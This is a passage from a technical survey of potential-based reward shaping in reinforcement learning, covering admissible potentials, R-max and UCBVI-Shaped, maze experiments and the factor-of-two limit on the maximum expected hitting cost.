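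Müller and Kudenko first show the effect with a table, in a 25-by-25 grid with V* as the potential. With initial Q-values of −1 or 1, Q-learning did not find a good policy within 100,000 steps. It did so quickly with initial values of 0, although its performance took much longer to settle. The best start was slightly below zero. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its explanation requires −0.01.)

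The harmless range in the two-state example shows why a slight underestimate works well. With Φ(s) = 4.5 and initial Q-values of −x, every action in s effectively starts at 4.5 − x. If x is between 0 and 2, an untried action looks better than going left but worse than going right, so the learner stops going left after trying it and keeps going right once it has tried that. Müller and Kudenko's learners took a random action 5% of the time, so they depended less on optimism than R-max does.

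Initial values are hard to control in a network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to every shaping reward except those for entering a terminal state. If an ordinary step pays r and the Q-values start at Q₀, they recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

When r = 0, this shift simply cancels Q₀.

The experimenters tested the formula in a grid with a potential based on the distance to the goal, using initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the learner found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched its initial Q-values. When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the matching shift worked, and some of the five runs still failed. The shift made the potential so negative that ending an episode earned a large shaping reward, even when the episode ended only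 because it reached the 250-step limit.

Müller and Kudenko then trained deep Q-networks on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99, averaging ten runs for each shift.

- In Cart Pole, the learner receives 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright. With b at or below zero, it learned faster than without shaping. With a positive b, which lowers the potential, its performance stayed close to zero. A lower potential also rewards the learner for ending the episode, which here means letting the pole fall.
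- In Mountain Car, every step costs 1 until a car reaches the top of a hill. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. It lowers the potential by 100, the discounted cost of never reaching the top, and so removes most of the optimism in an initial value near zero.

These two experiments provide little evidence about the networks' initial values. Those values were mostly between −1 and 1, which changes the recommended b by at most 0.01, and the tested shifts were much larger. Networks pose a further problem for any potential because each update can also change the values of states the learner has never visited. Optimism about an action may therefore disappear before the learner tries it.

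### How to notice lock-in

A locked-in learner's predictions are correct. In the two-state example, the learner expects 0.25 from each step to the left and receives it. Its record would be the same in an environment where going right led to nothing and its policy was optimal, so the record can't be used to distinguish the two environments.

Lim and DeJong could detect the problem because they had designed the tasks and knew the optimal policy. They compared the learner's policy with it after every 200-step episode, and stopped a run only when more than 95% of the last 500 episodes had ended with the optimal policy. When the optimal policy is unknown, an operator can compare the learner's reward with that of a human, an existing controller or a second learner with a higher potential. If any of these does clearly better from the same states, the first learner is probably locked into a suboptimal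 policy. The operator can also make the learner take its untried actions m times, which has almost no downside in the two-state example but could be dangerous for a real robot.

With Φ(s) = 2, the learner can detect from its own tables that the state potential is too low. It soon calculates a value of 2.5 for s from known pairs alone. Since it can achieve 2.5, V*(s) must be at least that high, so the potential is inadmissible. This does not show that a better action exists, because the same thing happens when u = 4 and the learner has already found the optimal policy. If the table instead holds a separate value for each action, the learner may not be able to detect the problem. An initial value of 2 for going right would be admissible if right were a poor action, and the learner has no data to show that it is a good one.

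## Potentials built from knowledge of the domain, and their results in mazes

A designer has to keep the potential at or above V* without knowing V*, usually by solving an easier problem. Removing obstacles or bad luck from a task never lowers the best achievable value, so the optimal value of the easier task is an upper bound for the real one. The straight-line distance used in A* is a bound of this kind, because it is the length of the best route when no terrain is in the way.

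The experiments of 2008 to 2010 applied this idea to mazes. In Grzes and Kudenko's maze, the learner moves up, down, left or right from a start square to a goal. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Every move gives a reward of −0.01, entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The calculations below assume that a move into a wall leaves the learner where it is.

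### Distance to the goal

One move covers at most one square. A learner that is h squares from the goal therefore needs at least h moves, and V*(s) is at most 1 − 0.01h. This holds whether h is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows to cross, or the straight-line distance, which is never longer. The bound is valid for any walls and slip probabilities, but the designer has to know where the goal is and the penalty for each move, and there must be no hidden tunnels.

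Asmuth and colleagues used a tighter estimate:

Φ(s) = step reward × h(s)/ρ + goal reward,

where ρ is the highest probability with which any outcome of an action occurs, here 0.8. If a move succeeds on 80% of tries, covering one square takes 1.25 tries on average. At a distance of 20 squares, the correction lowers the potential from 0.80 to 0.75.

### A one-step test

There is a way to check a potential without computing V*. If

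Φ(s) ≥ max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)]

in every state, then Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) in every state. The right-hand side is the most a learner can get by acting for one step and then collecting the potential of the state it reaches. If this never exceeds Φ(s), then acting for two steps and collecting the potential afterwards can't exceed it either, and the same goes for any number of steps. With γ below 1, the potential at the end fades to nothing and only the real rewards remain. With γ = 1, the argument needs an optimal policy that eventually reaches the goal, and a potential there that is at least what the goal is worth.

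In the two-state example, the potentials Φ(s) = 4.6 and Φ(G) = 5.1 pass, since 0.9 × 5.1 = 4.59 is below 4.6 and 0.95 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.09 is below 5.1. The potentials Φ(s) = 4.5 and Φ(G) = 10 are also admissible, but they fail because 0.9 × 10 = 9 exceeds 4.5. Passing proves that a potential is admissible, but a potential that fails may still be admissible.

The test requires the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning system usually doesn't know. For a distance potential, however, it is enough to know an upper limit on the expected progress per move. Treating the goal reward as the value of the goal square simplifies the calculation, because every move then has a reward of −0.01. If a move is expected to reduce h by p squares, the right-hand side equals Φ(s) + 0.01 × (p/ρ − 1), so the potential passes if p never exceeds ρ.

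The next table applies this to the Manhattan distance with ρ = 0.8. "Diagonal" means the goal is in a different row and column from the learner, so one of the two slips also brings the learner closer.

| Position of the goal | Walls beside the learner | Expected progress | Right-hand side minus Φ(s), in step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight ahead | none | 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 | −0.25 |
| straight ahead | both sides | 0.8 | 0 |
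| diagonal | none | 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0 |
| diagonal | on the side of the helpful slip | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | −0.125 |
| diagonal | on the side of the harmful slip | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | +0.125 |

In the last row, the wall blocks the slip away from the goal but not the helpful one. The test fails there by 0.125 of a step cost, or 0.00125 in reward.

### Where the corrected distance is too low

Since a failed test is inconclusive, admissibility beside such walls must be shown another way, which is sometimes possible. For example, in a closed room of 2 × 2 squares with the goal in the opposite corner, the test fails at the start, but the best policy takes exactly 2.5 moves on average, which is 2/0.8. Later slips backward cancel the learner's gain from helpful slips in the first square.

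This balance no longer holds with just one more column. The table gives the average number of moves to the goal in a closed room with three columns and two rows, followed by h/0.8 in brackets. The policy is to go right until the last column and then up.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2.75 (2.5) | 1.39 (1.25) | goal |
| Bottom row | 3.64 (3.75) | 2.5 (2.5) | 1.39 (1.25) |

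From the bottom left square, the learner needs 3.64 moves on average, fewer than the 3.75 that the formula gives. V* is at least 0.9636 there, above the potential of 0.9625. The corrected Manhattan distance is therefore inadmissible in this room, although Grześ cites the 2008 paper as showing that the correction leads to an optimistic value function. The correction counts only the intended outcome as progress, but along a wall a slip can bring progress too.

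Dividing the Manhattan distance by 0.9 instead of 0.8 gives a potential that passes the test everywhere, whatever the walls. The two slips go in opposite directions, so at most one can reduce the distance, and expected progress per step never exceeds 0.9. For the straight-line distance, expected progress is at most √(0.8² + 0.1²), or about 0.806, so dividing by 0.81 is safe.

The mistake also does little harm in a maze of moderate size. Since dividing by 0.9 gives a valid upper bound, dividing by 0.8 can be too low by at most 0.0014 per square of distance. In a 25×25 maze, where the Manhattan distance is at most 48, the underestimate is at most 0.067. By the earlier argument about slightly low potentials, the learner's permanent loss cannot exceed that amount.

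### Distances with discounting

A potential equal to the negative distance to the goal can be much too low when γ is below 1. If every step costs 1, γ is 0.9 and the goal is 100 steps away, the discounted cost of the trip is just under 10, so a potential of −100 is about 90 too low. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) discounts the distance estimates of planning programs before turning them into potentials, so an estimate of h unit-cost steps becomes 1 + γ + … + γ^(h−1).

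The ρ correction does not work for this formula. Suppose the learner is one square from the goal and each try succeeds with probability 0.5. It needs two tries on average, and two steps have a discounted cost of 1.9. The true expected cost is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82, because discounting reduces the cost of long unlucky runs. A potential based on the average number of tries would therefore be too low again, but using the smallest possible number of steps is safe.

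### Knowledge about single actions

A distance is easy to define in a maze, but not in every task. Grześ mentions a device that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. Its designers know how one step leads to the next, but not how likely a particular person is to follow a prompt. *PAC-MDP Learning with Knowledge-based Admissible Models*, written by Grześ and Kudenko and also included as a chapter of the thesis, derives upper bounds from this kind of partial knowledge in two ways.

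The *free-space assumption* is that nothing blocks any action and that every action has its most likely result. In the maze, this removes the walls and the slips. For the hand-washing device, it means the user always behaves like a healthy person. *All-outcomes determinization* needs only a list of the possible results of each action. It replaces each action with several imaginary ones, one for each result, and the planner can choose any of them. The planner FF-Replan had used the same method to plan in random environments without their probabilities. In both cases, the imaginary actions are used only to calculate values, and the learner still takes the real, unreliable ones.

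The proof for all-outcomes determinization is by induction on the sweeps of value iteration. All values start at an upper limit, so they are at least as high as the true ones. In each sweep, the determinized model uses the value of the best possible next state, while the real environment gives an average over possible next states. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the values are still at least as high as the true ones after every sweep. The designer has to know all possible outcomes and the rewards, though Grzes and Kudenko point out that an overestimate of the average reward is also enough.

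The free-space proof is similar, but an action's most likely result may not be its best, so the proof also requires every other result to be the most likely result of some other action in the same state. In the maze, an agent going right may slip upwards, but moving up is the normal result of going up, so the model still includes it. Bumping into a wall and staying put is not the normal result of any action, but it wastes a move, so leaving it out is harmless.

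The published proof leaves out rewards when it compares actions, so it is valid only if the actions have similar rewards. Suppose a light push has a reward of −0.01 and opens a door one time in ten, while using a key has a reward of −1 and always opens it. Pushing until the door opens gives a total reward of −0.1 on average. The free-space model assumes that pushing never works, so it values getting through the door at −1, which is too low by 0.9. All-outcomes determinization values it at −0.01 and stays admissible. In the maze every move has the same reward, so the problem does not arise.

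Both models assign a state in the maze the same value, 1 minus 0.01 times its Manhattan distance to the goal, but they provide different information about individual actions. The next table shows the initial values when the goal is ten moves away, up and to the right.

| Move | Free-space model | All-outcomes model |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| up | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| left | 0.88 | 0.90 |
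| down | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A move left can slip upwards and bring the learner closer to the goal, so it has the same value as a move up in the all-outcomes model. A move has a lower value only if none of its three possible results brings the learner closer, as when the goal is in the same row and the learner moves directly away from it.

The free-space values can be too low for a bad action. In the closed 2 × 2 room, a learner that goes left from the start bumps into a wall and needs about 3.4 moves in total. The free-space estimate is 4 moves, because it assumes that going left puts the learner one square further from the goal. This is harmless because the guarantee requires optimism only about the best action in each state, and the estimates for going right and up are still high enough.

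The thesis also builds ρ into both models by dividing negative rewards by ρ and multiplying positive ones by ρ. Multiplying positive rewards by ρ is unsafe in a task where the learner can try again. Next to the goal, in a corridor with walls on both sides, the true value is 1 − 0.0125 = 0.9875, because a slip adds only one more move. The rule gives about 0.79. Taken literally, it could stop a learner from trying a new entrance to the goal once it knew another route with a value of 0.8. The distance formula avoids this by not scaling the goal reward.

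### Shaped R-max in the first mazes

Asmuth and colleagues tested their potential in a 15×15 maze with fixed rewards that the learner knew in advance. They report that the learner benefited from both its model and the potential.

Grzes and Kudenko took up the case where nobody can supply a potential by hand. They compared four learners in their maze with m = 5, averaging 30 runs of 1,500 episodes each:

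- plain R-max;
- R-max with the straight-line distance divided by 0.8;
- R-max with a potential from the free-space model, fixed throughout the run;
- R-max with the same potential, updated as the learner discovered walls.

Plain R-max collected the least reward. The straight-line potential and the fixed free-space potential did clearly better, and their curves coincided after about 50 episodes. The updated potential did best. By the end all four learners earned the same reward per episode, so the gaps between them came from reward lost during exploration. Plotting reward against the number of moves instead of episodes widened the gaps.

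The tie between the two fixed potentials is not very surprising, because neither is better everywhere. The free-space potential uses the longer Manhattan distance but does not correct for slips, while the straight-line potential corrects for slips but uses a shorter distance. At 20 columns from the goal in the same row, the free-space potential is 0.80 and the straight-line potential is 0.75. At 10 columns and 10 rows from the goal, they are 0.80 and 0.82.

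### Updating the potential during the run

The updating learner keeps two models of the maze. One is the usual R-max model, which doesn't use a state-action pair's data until the pair has been tried m times. The other starts with the free-space assumption, recorded as one imaginary success for each move, and is updated immediately after every observation. After four bumps into a wall, this second model has one imaginary success in five tries. Whenever a pair becomes known, the planner solves the second model to get a new potential, then replans with it. The potential behind a wall can therefore fall before R-max has finished learning about the wall.

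Early data can also make the second model inaccurate. A move that works 80% of the time slips three times in a row with probability 0.008. The model then has one success in four tries and greatly underestimates the move's reliability. The potential of nearby squares may fall below V*, and the learner may stop trying the move that would correct the error.

Grzes and Kudenko's repair starts when no pair has become known for 100 episodes. It adds imaginary successes to every pair with fewer than m entries in the second model, until each has m. The move with three slips gets one more success, which gives it two successes in five entries. If this raises the potential enough, the learner resumes exploring.

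An estimate of 0.4 is half the true 0.8, so the repair does not guarantee Φ ≥ V*. Grzes and Kudenko claim admissibility only relative to R-max with the chosen m, and they are right in that sense, because R-max would also estimate 0.4 if the two remaining tries succeeded. Rao and Whiteson's V-MAX assumes at every step that the remaining tries will succeed, so it never needs a reset. The 2009 learner can spend 100 episodes on a worse policy before its reset.

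In the journal version, *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2010) say the method's main shortcoming is that it requires knowledge of the goal and of each action's effects in free space. They argue that this knowledge is often available when a good distance estimate is not.

### Models against potentials

The 2010 experiments on admissible models used a 25×25 maze with the same slips and rewards, with m = 5 and each learner run 10 times. They compared plain R-max, shaped R-max with straight-line and Manhattan potentials, and R-max with the free-space or all-outcomes model in place of the uniform value for unknown pairs. The last two learners plan with the measured transitions for known pairs and the optimistic model for unknown ones.

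Plain R-max was again the slowest. The straight-line potential helped, the Manhattan potential helped more, and R-max with an admissible model learned fastest, with or without the ρ correction. To make the comparison fairer, Grześ also gave the Manhattan learner the same knowledge about individual actions. All-outcomes knowledge added almost nothing, which fits the tied values in the table above. Free-space knowledge improved shaping a lot, though the free-space model still did best.

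According to Grześ, an admissible model outperforms shaping because it influences the learner from the first move, when every state-action pair is still unknown, whereas the planner uses shaping rewards only for known pairs. Grześ concludes in the thesis that a model will beat shaping in most cases, but limits the claim to PAC-MDP algorithms, tasks where such models are available, and potentials like the straight-line and Manhattan distances.

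This explanation depends on how the shaped learner valued unknown pairs. In the experiments, these pairs had value Vmax = 1 in the shaped task, which is the choice W = Vmax from the earlier section. The next table shows the values without the shaping offset Φ(s) so that they are comparable, and s′ is the square the move normally leads to.

| Learner | Value of an untried move in s |
|---|---|
| Plain R-max | 1 |
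| Manhattan potential | 1 + Φ(s) |
| Manhattan potential with free-space knowledge | 1 + Φ(s′) |
| Free-space model | −0.01 + value of s′ in the combined model |
| Table of initial values from the same knowledge | −0.01 + Φ(s′) |

The last row describes the version of R-max that starts each pair at U(s,a), which was not one of the learners in the experiment. Like the free-space model, it uses the knowledge from the first move onward. A potential with W = 0 would also affect unknown pairs from the start. The delay that Grześ describes is therefore a property of one way of adding shaping to R-max.

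The effect of the additional 1 depends on the goal square's potential. The distance formula gives Φ(goal) = 1, since h is zero there. If the program used that value, the leftover term also added 1 to every completed route. The two additions cancel, and the learner chooses as if W and the goal's potential were both zero. The rule in Grześ's thesis, which sets the last shaping reward to zero, adds nearly the same amount to completed routes. Under the rule from Grześ's 2017 paper, which sets the goal's potential to zero, only untried moves would keep the additional 1. The learner would then keep trying moves almost everywhere in the maze before settling on a route.

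The 2009 results suggest that the two additions cancelled, at least in those runs. The shaped learner kept its lead over plain R-max to the end, which is hard to explain if it had to try at least as many pairs in a different order. If the same was true in 2010, a delay in using the knowledge cannot account for much of the model's advantage.

One difference is that R-max can distinguish between the untried moves in a square when it uses the free-space model, but chooses among them at random when it uses a potential. Rao and Whiteson also blame this random choice for R-max's poor results in practice. A table of initial values would remove this difference.

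The combined model has another advantage that a fixed potential lacks. A plan that uses a fixed potential ends at the first untried move and receives a fixed estimate there, while a plan in the combined model continues through unknown pairs and may reach known ones again. Suppose an untried move leads to a square that the fixed potential places five moves from the goal, but the learner knows from earlier visits that the only way out of that square is a 30-move detour. The combined model includes the detour in the plan, so the learner has less reason to try the move. The potential that Grzes and Kudenko update during the run benefits from known walls in the same way.

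Comparing the free-space model with a table of initial values built from the same knowledge would settle the matter, but no published run from 2008 to 2010 includes a learner that uses such a table.

### Comparison with exploration bonuses

Kolter and Ng had criticised PAC-MDP algorithms for having no good way to use prior knowledge. Their own algorithm, the Bayesian exploration bonus (BEB), represents prior knowledge as imaginary observations, but it is not PAC-MDP because its bonus shrinks too fast. The thesis therefore compares R-max with BEB and with Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB, whose bonus, β/√n, shrinks more slowly. A fourth learner, greedy optimistic, starts with high values but adds no bonus.

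| Knowledge | Early learning | Performance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | BEB and MBIE-EB much faster than R-max | R-max best, greedy optimistic worst |
| All-outcomes | BEB and greedy optimistic fastest | both as good as R-max |
| Free-space | R-max as fast as BEB and greedy optimistic, or slightly faster | these three equal, MBIE-EB lower |

Without prior knowledge, R-max explores for a long time before reaching its better final policy. Knowledge of the free space removes most of that exploration. The comparison favors the competitors, since Grześ chose the best bonus size β for each of them and left m at 5. The bonus sizes were small, from 0.08 to 0.4, and came from tuning, not from a proof. With knowledge available, the greedy learner did about as well as BEB, so the prior observations may have mattered more than the bonus.

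These results all come from one maze design in which every move is equally reliable. According to the thesis, gains should be larger in tasks with many more states, where a distance is hard to define, but it leaves those tasks to later work.

### What the guarantee covers in these mazes

The sample-complexity bounds do not apply directly to any of these runs. They contain powers of 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite when γ = 1, and they assume rewards between 0 and 1, while each move in the maze has a reward of −0.01. The optimism argument still holds, because every run can end at the goal and an endless run only accumulates negative reward. A polynomial bound on the number of poor steps would need a separate proof, with something like the longest time to reach the goal in place of 1/(1 − γ).

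The choice m = 5 is also too low for the guarantee to hold. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* describes such low values as usual in experiments with PAC-MDP algorithms. With five tries, a move that works 80% of the time fails every time with probability 0.00032. A 25×25 maze has 2,500 state-action pairs, so if all of them became known, about one would be modeled as never working. The maze usually has another route that is nearly as good, which may be why the final policies were not visibly worse.

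### Walls that the potential ignores

A distance that ignores walls is admissible, but it may be uninformative in a maze where the only route to the goal is through a single gap. Grześ and Kudenko expect shaping to help R-max where a distance estimate helps search, and search gains little when following the estimate leads into a dead end.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this effect in agents trained with PPO, a method that adjusts a neural network's policy directly and does not plan with a model. The agent crossed a 9×9 grid divided by a line of lava with one opening, and saw only the squares around itself. In 160 runs over two tasks, they compared potentials based on straight-line distance with potentials based on the length of the shortest open path.

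In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. The potentials were negative and rose to zero at the end of a run, so stepping into lava, which ended the run, earned a shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward was about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state would turn the reward for stepping into lava into a loss of about 0.5.

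R-max is less easily misled by such a potential, because after m tries it records that a wall blocks the way and then plans around it. It still has to make those tries at every square along the wall that looks promising. A designer who has a map can avoid most of them by using the length of the shortest open path instead of the Manhattan distance. Both are admissible because no move can shorten the remaining distance by more than one square.

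## Potentials in learners that use exploration bonuses

R-max relies fully on its potential until the m-th try of an action and then drops it at once. Many later model-based learners use every observation immediately and, like Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB, rely on an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√n instead of high initial values. A potential can still help these learners by limiting how large the bonus has to be and how high any value can go.

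### Regret over many episodes

UCBVI, by Mohammad Azar, Ian Osband and Rémi Munos, is a bonus learner for tasks with episodes of H steps. Before each episode it plans backwards from the last step, using its estimated transition probabilities and a bonus of roughly H/√n. It then follows the plan and updates its estimates. Its regret after T episodes is the sum of V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) over those episodes, where s₀ is the starting state and π is the policy followed in each episode.

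If a theorem limits the regret to 100√T, up to 100,000 of the first million episodes can fall short by 1 or more. This limit grows with T, whereas a PAC bound would keep it constant. However, the average loss per episode, at most 100/√T, goes to zero as T grows, which rules out the small permanent errors that a PAC bound allows. Dann and colleagues designed an algorithm for episodic tasks that has both guarantees with high probability, but it does not use a potential.

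### Two uses for one estimate

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give UCBVI an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's value. They describe its quality by a factor β ≥ 1:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s).

For example, if Ṽ(s) = 5 and β = 1.5, the true value lies between 5 and 7.5. The UCBVI-Shaped algorithm uses the estimate Ṽ in two places.

The first is the bonus, which has to cover the sampling error in the predicted value of the next state. An average of n numbers no larger than B is typically off by at most about B/√n. Plain UCBVI knows only that no value exceeds H, so it uses B = H. With the estimate, the bonus for a pair becomes

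16β√(L × average of Ṽ(s′)²/n) + 12βṼmax × L/n, but never more than 2βṼmax,

where the average is over the next states observed so far, Ṽmax is the highest estimate, and L stands for logarithmic factors. If H is 20 but the next states are worth at most 2, the main part of the bonus needs only a hundredth as many tries to shrink to a given size.

The second use is to cap every value the planner computes for s at βṼ(s).

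Gupta and colleagues call this reward shaping, but the algorithm never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward. The potential is Φ = βṼ, and the right-hand half of the condition, V* ≤ βṼ, is admissibility. Their formal theorem assumes only this half. The left-hand half, Ṽ ≤ V*, ensures that the cap exceeds V*(s) by at most (β − 1)Ṽ(s), which matters for some smaller terms in the full bound.

The proof of optimism uses backward induction over the steps of the episode. After the last step, all values are zero. If the values at one step are at least V*, only sampling error can make the planner underestimate an action at the previous step, and the bonus covers that error. The cap cannot push the result below V*, because βṼ is at least V*.

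If βṼ is too low, the cap can make the learner settle permanently on a suboptimal policy. Suppose a learner is in a long corridor where each move goes one square left or right, and an episode has 20 steps. The goal is 8 squares to the left of the start, and a learner that reaches it stays there and receives a reward of 1 per step, so V*(s₀) = 20 − 8 = 12. One square to the right of the start is another square where the learner can stay, with a reward of 0.25 per step, or 4.75 in total. If the cap on the first square to the left is 4, then once the bonuses have shrunk, the learner values going left at about 4 and going right at 4.75. It therefore settles on the right and receives 7.25 less per episode than it would at the goal.

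R-max could make the same mistake until it has tried going left m times, but after that it would discard the estimate. UCBVI-Shaped always keeps the cap, so it may still value the route at 4 after reaching the goal hundreds of times.

A designer who is unsure of β can select it automatically during learning. Gupta and colleagues run versions of the learner with different candidates for β and gradually favour the versions that collect more reward. The regret still grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the largest candidate makes βṼ admissible.

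### Which states drop out of the bound

The cap also limits what the learner can expect from an action. Once the bonuses are small, its value for taking a in s is at most about

r(s,a) + β × (average Ṽ of the next states).

If this value is below V*(s) by at least Δ > 0, the learner stops choosing a after a limited number of tries, because optimism keeps the estimated value of the best action at V*(s) or above. Gupta and colleagues call such a pair *Δ-pseudosuboptimal*. States reachable only through such pairs drop out of the main term of the regret bound. The informal argument in an earlier section was that an admissible potential keeps R-max out of regions not worth visiting, and this theorem establishes a similar saving for a learner that uses bonuses.

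In the corridor without the second resting place, a wrong first move leaves the learner 9 squares from the goal with 19 steps to go, where V* is 10. If every cap is 10% above V*, the cap there is 11. This is below 12, so the learner eventually stops making the move. The same is true of every later wrong move off the direct route.

In the theorem, the same square at two different steps counts as two states, so the corridor has 180 reachable states. Only the 20 on the direct route remain, though more remain under looser caps.

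| Caps | Highest cap | States that remain | Main term of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every state | 20 | 180 | 1 |
| 50% above V* | 18 | 62 | 0.53 |
| 20% above V* | 14.4 | 29 | 0.29 |
| 10% above V* | 13.2 | 20 | 0.22 |
| exactly V* | 12 | 20 | 0.20 |

The last column follows from the theorem. Let C = βṼmax be the highest cap, S′ the number of states that remain, and B the number of pseudosuboptimal pairs in those states, which form the boundary of the pruned region. Without constants, logarithms and some smaller terms, the regret after T episodes is at most

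H × C × √(S′AT) + C² × √(HB) × (the smaller of √(SA)/Δ and C√(HB)/Δ²).

The first part comes from exploring the states that remain. The second comes from finding out that the boundary actions are bad, and it grows only logarithmically with T. A larger Δ makes the second part smaller but may prune fewer states. The bound holds for the best choice of Δ, and the learner does not need that value as an input.

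The second part can be very large. In the corridor with caps 10% above V*, the proof allows the learner to try each boundary action more than 30 million times before it must stop.

The main term also compares poorly with H√(SAT), the best bound for UCBVI without an estimate, which relies on a more careful treatment of variance. By these formulas, the bound with 10% caps is about four times higher, even though it counts only a ninth of the states. Part of the difference arises because the proof is looser than necessary. The learner visits only H pairs per episode, so √H should be enough in place of the first H, which would make the two bounds about equal. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not start from the best available analysis, and they expect a large improvement only where few states remain.

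Estimates for state-action pairs can reduce the regret bound in a different way. In Golowich and Moitra's *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021), when predictions of Q* are accurate, the bound depends on a smaller "fooling set" instead of the full set of pairs. Gupta and colleagues point out that such bounds still grow at least with the number of states. The 2009 bound for R-max has the same limitation, since its N is at least S.

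### Experiments with bonuses and caps

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in three deterministic mazes where only the goal gives a reward. The mazes were an open 8×8 grid, a 10×10 maze with a single corridor from the start to the goal, and a 10×20 double corridor with the start in the middle and the goal on the left. They made each Ṽ by multiplying V* in every state by a random factor, and averaged the results over three runs. The bonus was 0.1 × Ṽ/√n. They chose the 0.1 by tuning rather than taking it from the proof.

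The learner with both the scaled bonus and the cap generally had the lowest regret. The cap alone usually came second, ahead of the scaled bonus alone and plain UCBVI. The estimate helped most in the double corridor, where it kept the learner out of most of the right half. It helped much less in the single corridor, where all exploration leads in the same direction. Large errors in Ṽ did little harm in the open grid but slowed learning considerably in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal.

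Some of these estimates were probably inadmissible. For β = 1.5, the paper's appendix gives factors between 0.5 and 1.5. The cap of 1.5Ṽ is lower than V* in any state with a factor below 2/3, which would be about one state in six if the factors were uniformly distributed. The learner may have worked despite this because only the goal gives a reward in these mazes, so there was no inferior reward to settle on. Adding random noise to Ṽ also increased regret, but the learner still did better than plain UCBVI.

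In another test, the experimenters added Ṽ directly to the reward, as many practical systems do. When Ṽ was a poor estimate, this learner got stuck far from the goal, whereas UCBVI-Shaped reached it. The direct addition is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is optimal. Unlike the bonus in UCBVI-Shaped, it also does not fade as data accumulate.

All these experiments started from an estimate derived from V*. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) studies how a program could learn such an estimate, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) computes upper bounds on V* from recorded data.

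### When shaping changes only the rewards

*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) gives a much less encouraging result for a learner that receives only shaped rewards. The setting has no episodes or discounting. The learner tries to maximise its average reward per step, and its regret after T steps is T times the best possible average minus the reward it has collected. Without discounting, the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

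The main example is UCRL2, an algorithm by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer. For each state-action pair, UCRL2 keeps a range of rewards and transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and it plans with the most favourable combination. Its original regret bound grows with the *diameter*, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The diameter ignores rewards, so a long trip with high rewards throughout counts as much as an equally long trip with none.

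Dai and Walter therefore replace the length of a trip with its cost. If r_max is the highest possible reward, each step costs r_max − r, where r is the reward on that step. The *hitting cost* from s to s′ is the expected total cost of getting there by the cheapest policy. The *maximum expected hitting cost*, κ, is the highest such cost over all pairs of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

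34 × max(1, κ) × S × √(AT × log(T/δ)).

The cost matters because it limits how much state values can differ in UCRL2's optimistic model, and larger differences would allow larger planning errors. The learner could travel from the worse of two states to the better one at a cost of at most κ, so their values differ by at most κ.

### The two-state example

In Dai and Walter's example, r_max is 1 and there are two states, X and Y. Every action gives a reward of 0.89 in X and 0.90 in Y. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is, and the other moves it to the other state with probability 0.05. A trip in either direction therefore takes 20 steps on average. Compared with earning r_max at every step, the agent loses an expected 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 in reward going from X to Y and 20 × 0.10 = 2 going back.

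The best policy is to go to Y and stay there, but in X, staying and trying to leave give the same reward. With Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 0.1, trying to leave X gives 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.895 on average, while staying gives 0.89. In Y, trying to leave gives 0.895 on average, while staying gives 0.90. The action with the higher immediate reward is now the right one in both states.

The potential makes the trip from X to Y cheaper by 0.1 and the return trip more expensive by the same amount.

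| Φ(Y) | Cost from X to Y | Cost from Y to X | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The potential in the last row is exact. A learner that starts in X instead of Y loses 0.01 per step for 20 steps on average, so Y is worth 0.2 more than X. This potential still leaves κ at 2.2, because a potential lowers κ only by evening out the two costs, and accurate value estimates don't necessarily do that.

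### The factor-of-two limit

The round-trip cost is 4.2 in every row because shaping rewards cancel around any loop. The larger of the two one-way costs is at least half of that, so no potential can bring κ below 2.1 here.

The general proof uses the same argument. Take the two states whose hitting cost equals κ. The round trip between them costs at least κ, since the way back cannot have a negative cost. Shaping leaves the cost of the round trip unchanged, so one direction still costs at least κ/2. Subtracting the potential again is also a form of shaping, so a potential cannot more than double κ either:

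κ/2 ≤ κ with shaping ≤ 2κ.

The theorem requires κ to be finite and the best average reward to be below r_max. The regret bound is proportional to κ once κ exceeds 1, so a potential can at most halve or double it. Dai and Walter also derive a sample-complexity bound that grows with κ², which a potential could change by up to a factor of 4. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) calls the factor-of-two limit surprising.

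### Why larger savings are still possible

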